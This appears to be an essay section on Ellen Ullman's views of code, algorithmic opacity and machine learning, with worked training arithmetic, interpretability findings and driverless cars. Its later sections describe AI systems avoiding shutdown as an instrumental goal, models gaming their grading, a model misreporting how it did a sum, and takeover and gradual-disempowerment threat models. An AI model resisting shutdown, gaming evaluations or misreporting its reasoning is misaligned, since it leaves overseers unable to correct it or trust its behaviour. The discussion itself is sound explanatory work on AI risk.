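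Audits also partly address Ullman's worry about closed code. Gao and colleagues could measure how models treated different names without reading the models' code. But an auditor has to know what to measure. One who had checked the health-care algorithm only against its stated target, cost, would have passed it. Finding the bias required someone to ask whether cost was the right target, and Ullman wanted more people involved who would ask such questions.

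Ullman's remedy was to have philosophers, social workers, nannies, police officers and immigrants learn some programming. Most would never do it for a living, but they would know that people write programs and can change them. Kusner and Loftus also call for a more equitable workforce, arguing that the shortage of women and minorities in machine learning contributes directly to unfair algorithms. Their example is face-detection software that struggles with Black faces, probably because its makers trained it mostly on White ones. A more varied team might notice the missing faces sooner, but the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues gives no reason to expect this unless someone is responsible for checking.

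Ullman took online programming courses herself and found them a narrow way into the field. They required a computer and an internet connection, which many of the people she had in mind lacked. In the algorithms course, Roughgarden said that the automatic grading could not test deep understanding and that he expected nothing of his online students. His students on campus could come to his office for help. Ullman also told Knowledge at Wharton that tools were taking over the easiest programming tasks, which are the ones beginners usually start with. AI can now do much more than those tasks, so an entry-level job may be an even less dependable way into programming.

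A more serious objection is that newcomers may have no say over a company's goals. Ullman is inconsistent about this. In the 2016 essay she writes that founders, project leaders and engineers influence what a product becomes, while venture capitalists know little about programming. A year later she told Meis that software engineers are not "in charge" of where technology goes, because investors choose the founders and the culture spreads down from there. Her encounter with the founder of the résumé app supports the later view. He more or less accepted her objection but saw no reason to change the product. A junior programmer who raised the same point in a meeting would have had even less influence and would have risked losing their salary.

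Ullman conceded to Meis that a "small army of new programmers" could not undo the damage technology had done, but she said it would be a start.

She looked to politics for the rest. In "Boom Two" she met the head of a startup who planned to set up Wi-Fi in the Tenderloin, a poor district of San Francisco, and reward technology workers for shopping there. She liked the idea until she stepped outside, among people lying on the sidewalk, and wondered why he had not mentioned the shelters, food banks and churches already working there. She told Lebkowsky that code helps when "strong political groups take the code into their own hands", and that such groups have to be able to survive failure. She recommended the women's movement of the 1970s to young women as a model. It had opened closed professions and won funding for women's sports, largely by pressing employers and lawmakers. O'Neil's audits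 would become compulsory through the same kind of pressure.

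## Machine learning, lost understanding and AI risk, from 2017

Teaching outsiders to program helps only if programmers can understand what a system does by looking inside it. While promoting *Life in Code* in 2017, Ullman began to doubt that they would still be able to. She told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning consists of "programs that write programs that write programs", and that the original programmers may eventually not know what is happening, sometimes with disastrous results.

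That October, in her online discussion with Lebkowsky, Ullman said the power of algorithms scared her more than old, badly understood code did. She said algorithms now influenced medical procedures, political allocations, stock markets and even whom people were likely to go to bed with. In machine learning, she wrote, "algorithms write algorithms write algorithms", and the people who wrote the first one "see the results, not how the code produced them." She concluded that human beings were losing agency, the ability to understand and change the decisions that govern their lives.

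Her detailed statements about machine learning seem to date from that book tour. In 2017 she was talking about systems that ranked posts, scored applicants and steered cars. She later wrote the introduction to *"You Are Not Expected to Understand This"* (2022), a collection of essays about influential pieces of code, which came out just before ChatGPT was released.

### One step of training

Training a model does not normally involve one program writing another. A minimal model multiplies its input *x* by one adjustable number, *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 1, and the training data contains a single example with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

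The training program then works out which way to move *w*. The squared error is (2*w* − 6)². Its slope, the rate at which the error changes as *w* rises, is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 when *w* is 1. The slope is negative, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from *w*, which gives 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now predicts 5.2, and the squared error has fallen to 0.64. A second step moves *w* to 2.92 and the prediction to 5.84. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3.

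Training changes only the value of *w*. The code stays the same, and its authors can still read it. Ullman came closer to this in an October 2017 interview with Costa (2022), in *Ellen Ullman on Code, Conscience, and the Museum of Me*, where she described an algorithm that looks at its results, changes itself and repeats the process until its authors lose track. But repetition isn't what makes a model hard to understand, since the model in the example still just multiplies by 3 after a million steps.

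A model's size is a bigger obstacle to understanding it. Suppose the model has a second adjustable number, *u*, and predicts *w* × *u* × *x*. It behaves identically whether *w* is 3 and *u* is 1, or *w* is 1.5 and *u* is 2, so a reader who knows only *w* can't tell what the model will predict. Large language models combine billions of such numbers in ways that no one can simplify to a single multiplication. Their makers know the training procedure and can see every number, but they can't tell from these why the model gave a particular answer.

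Ullman's conclusion therefore largely holds despite the flaws in her description of the mechanism. In *Fragments*, the software engineer Fowler (2026) makes a similar distinction. He writes that engineers who build a bridge or a locomotive expect it to behave in a controlled and well-understood way, so he prefers to speak of "nurturing" a thinking machine.

### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company or government may keep the workings secret. People may lack the technical training to follow them. A learned model may also be so large and complicated that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

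Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. The bank may refuse to show the applicant the software. Even if it does, she may be unable to read it. An engineer who can read it may find millions of numbers and still be unable to tell her why she was rejected. Burrell argued that knowing which kind of opacity is present is a key to choosing a remedy.

Ullman's programming lessons address only the lack of training. They would help the applicant read hand-written lending rules, but would not make the bank release those rules or make a huge model understandable. Ullman acknowledged part of this problem in a July 2017 conversation with Lopatto, *How Silicon Valley's past predicts its future*. She repeated her point that "people wrote this and other people can change it", but conceded that machine learning would make this "less and less true".

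Ullman was still giving the same advice in 2018, when she told women in Salon's *A woman's path to becoming a programmer* to learn enough code to "demystify algorithms". The advice still has some value for learned models, because someone who has worked through a training step knows to ask where the examples came from and who decided the right answers.

Ullman looked to government to address the secrecy around algorithms. She told Costa about a Bronx councilman who wanted New York City to examine the algorithms it used for police assignments, garbage collection and school places for bias. She said this was the kind of process she hoped for. That December the council passed a weaker version of the bill, which created a task force to study the matter. By 2019 members of the task force were complaining that the city had not told them which systems it used.

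Interpretability research tries to make models less opaque by working out what their numbers compute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, which showed that the Texas pattern had helped cause the original answer.

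The team also had the model add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in schools. A model that answers correctly can therefore still be wrong about how it reached the answer.

The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. Ullman was too sweeping if she meant that nobody can discover how a learned system produces a result. But explaining one answer falls far short of reading a whole model line by line with a pencil, as she had read the department store's sales program.

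### When programs do write programs

Ullman's phrase has since become literally true. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so a model can write part of the software that trains the next one.

The code that these models write is easier to understand than the models themselves. It is in ordinary programming languages, so a trained person can read any line, test the code or try to prove it correct. The danger is that there may be too much of it to read, or that people may stop trying because it usually works.

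Programmers had lost track of code long before AI wrote any. In the 1960s, when computer memory was scarce, they saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. As 2000 approached, companies had to find and correct those dates before their systems treated 2000 as 1900. Some of the original programmers told Ullman they had never expected their programs to stay in use so long. She told Knowledge at Wharton that the two-digit year was a rational choice at the time and that programmers had fixed it soon enough to prevent any major failure.

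People could rescue code written by AI in the same way, as long as enough of them could still read it. A trained model would be much harder to fix because it has no line of code that stores the year. Engineers can train the model further on corrected examples, but they then have to test whether the fault is gone and whether the training has changed anything else.

### The driverless car

Ullman made two claims in October 2017 that were specific enough to check. One was a forecast, in her discussion with Lebkowsky, that "we will have self-driving cars" but "not soon on a mass basis." She disliked cars that made decisions, and according to Kirkus Reviews' *Ellen Ullman*, she had bought the oldest and least complicated car she could find.

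The forecast was right for years. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American metropolitan areas, and it expanded to more cities in 2026, although it still accounts for a tiny share of American driving.

Ullman's reasons have held up less well. She thought driverless cars would need fresh lane markings, live data from cities about road work, and a common standard to let different makes communicate. She expected that standard to be a weak point, like the connections between modules she described in her 2012 op-ed. Waymo avoided most of these problems because its cars rely on their own sensors and on maps the company makes, and they respond to other vehicles mainly by tracking them. Ullman had also doubted that New York would pay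 for the necessary infrastructure, but when Waymo began testing there in 2025, the immediate obstacle was the law, which still required a person at the wheel.

Ullman also objected that self-driving cars miss how people drive. Drivers look far ahead, make eye contact and can tell from the way a car is moving that it is about to cut in. She told Lopatto that the first Google car crash she had heard of happened at a four-way stop, where the car followed the rule about who goes first while the human drivers were signaling with their eyes. She may have been remembering a 2009 test that The New York Times described in 2015. In that test the car got stuck, but did not crash, because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward.

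Either version supports her point about hand-written rules. But she also wrote that the software would throw away a century of human experience with cars, and machine learning now lets engineers use some of that experience. They can train a model on recordings of traffic to predict what nearby drivers will do, even though the car doesn't share their social instincts. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would be expected to have.

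### Facebook's ball of algorithms

People kept asking Ullman what Facebook could do about hate speech, fake news and Russian interference. She replied that the company was "a big ball of algorithms" and that humans could not possibly curate billions of posts.

A participant who posted as karish objected. Facebook had banned women karish knew after their political posts attracted many complaints, and had usually denied their appeals. A senior Facebook employee had told karish that very junior employees or contractors in India enforced the rules. That claim is secondhand, but Facebook certainly used human reviewers. In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg had announced that the company would add 3,000 people to the 4,500 who already reviewed reported posts.

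Ullman was wrong if she meant that software ran everything. Software ranked the posts users saw, but people made many of the decisions about which to remove. Another participant, Craig Maudlin, thought her point about agency mattered more, and observed that people had come to use "algorithm" as if humans could not carry one out. A contractor applying a rulebook to hundreds of complaints is also following a procedure, and it makes little difference to a woman who has lost her account and her appeal whether a person or a program applied the rule.

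Ullman had given Lopatto a better account of Facebook that summer. She said the company had fired the editors of its trending news list, and fake stories then rose to the top because the software ranked stories by clicks. Facebook then had to bring back human editors, she said. She complained that whenever something went wrong, the company blamed the algorithm "as though nobody wrote the algorithm."

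This complaint limits her claim that people are losing agency. Facebook's engineers knew they had set a ranking model to maximize clicks, even if they didn't understand every number in it, and they could have chosen another target. In the training example, someone could change the correct answer from 6 to 8 without interpreting *w*, and *w* would then move toward 4 instead of 3. The company therefore kept a good deal of control, while its users had very little. In karish's view, the big internet companies had deliberately built systems too large for people to supervise and preferred to ignore the harm this did to everyone else.

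### A capable machine with the wrong goal

According to the AI-risk critique, the main danger is capable AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend and cannot correct. Ullman spent much of her career doubting that machines could have minds, and she told Lopatto that her view of humanoid robots had not changed. But those doubts do not count against the arguments in the two best-known books on AI risk, because neither argument depends on machines feeling anything.

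In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a trivial or harmful one. Whatever the goal, some intermediate steps are likely to help, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. To try to avoid being switched off, the system only needs to plan well enough to recognize that it cannot finish its task once it is off. It does not need a desire to live, which Ullman considered the source of sentience.

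In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks the reader to imagine code that will carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the code is conscious, he argues, would not change anyone's prediction about what it will do. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

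Ullman could answer Bostrom and Russell only by showing that machines without bodies or social lives cannot become capable enough to be dangerous. She believed something like this, and told Lopatto that researchers had more or less settled that intelligence is embodied. Her view is not very reassuring given what language models and driverless cars can now do.

Her worry about lost understanding strengthens the case for AI risk. Training moves a model toward whatever its makers measure, even if they measure the wrong thing. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Engineers could check for this directly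 if they could read a model's goals in its numbers. They mostly can't, so they have to rely heavily on its behavior, which could look good only because the model is gaming the grading.

### Losing agency without a takeover

In 2017 Ullman described people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer influence the result, rather than machines seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and economies, they argue, have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, they argue, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, even if no AI system rebels.

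Ullman told Johnston, in *Ellen Ullman's Life in Code*, that Uber was ruining taxi drivers, many of them immigrants who had used the job to put their children through school. She said Uber's own drivers were temporary, until the company could replace them with self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but by 2025 its customers in Austin and Atlanta could be matched with a self-driving Waymo car.

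Ullman and Kulveit's group disagree about who is in control. Ullman blamed a small group of rich investors and the companies they funded, and told Meis that technology itself "does not have agency". Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that anyone will remain in charge. Competition may force companies and governments to keep replacing people, because those that refuse will fall behind, and eventually even the owners may lose their influence.

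Whether Ullman's remedy can work depends on how much bargaining power people keep. She told Costa about undocumented day laborers who were hired on street corners and sometimes cheated of their wages. They asked a group of programmers for an app that would let them warn one another about bad employers by license plate. She considered this a fine example of technology that began with the people who needed it. The app could protect them because an employer whom everyone avoids has nobody to do the work, but he could ignore their warnings if he could use a robot instead.

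Political organizing faces the same difficulty, since strikes and boycotts work only while somebody needs the people taking part. Organizing is also slow. Ullman, then in her late sixties, wrote in her discussion with Lebkowsky that opening up the technology industry would require local organizing and deep social change, adding, "I'll probably be pretty old when this happens." If Christiano's warning is right, most of that work would have to happen within three years.
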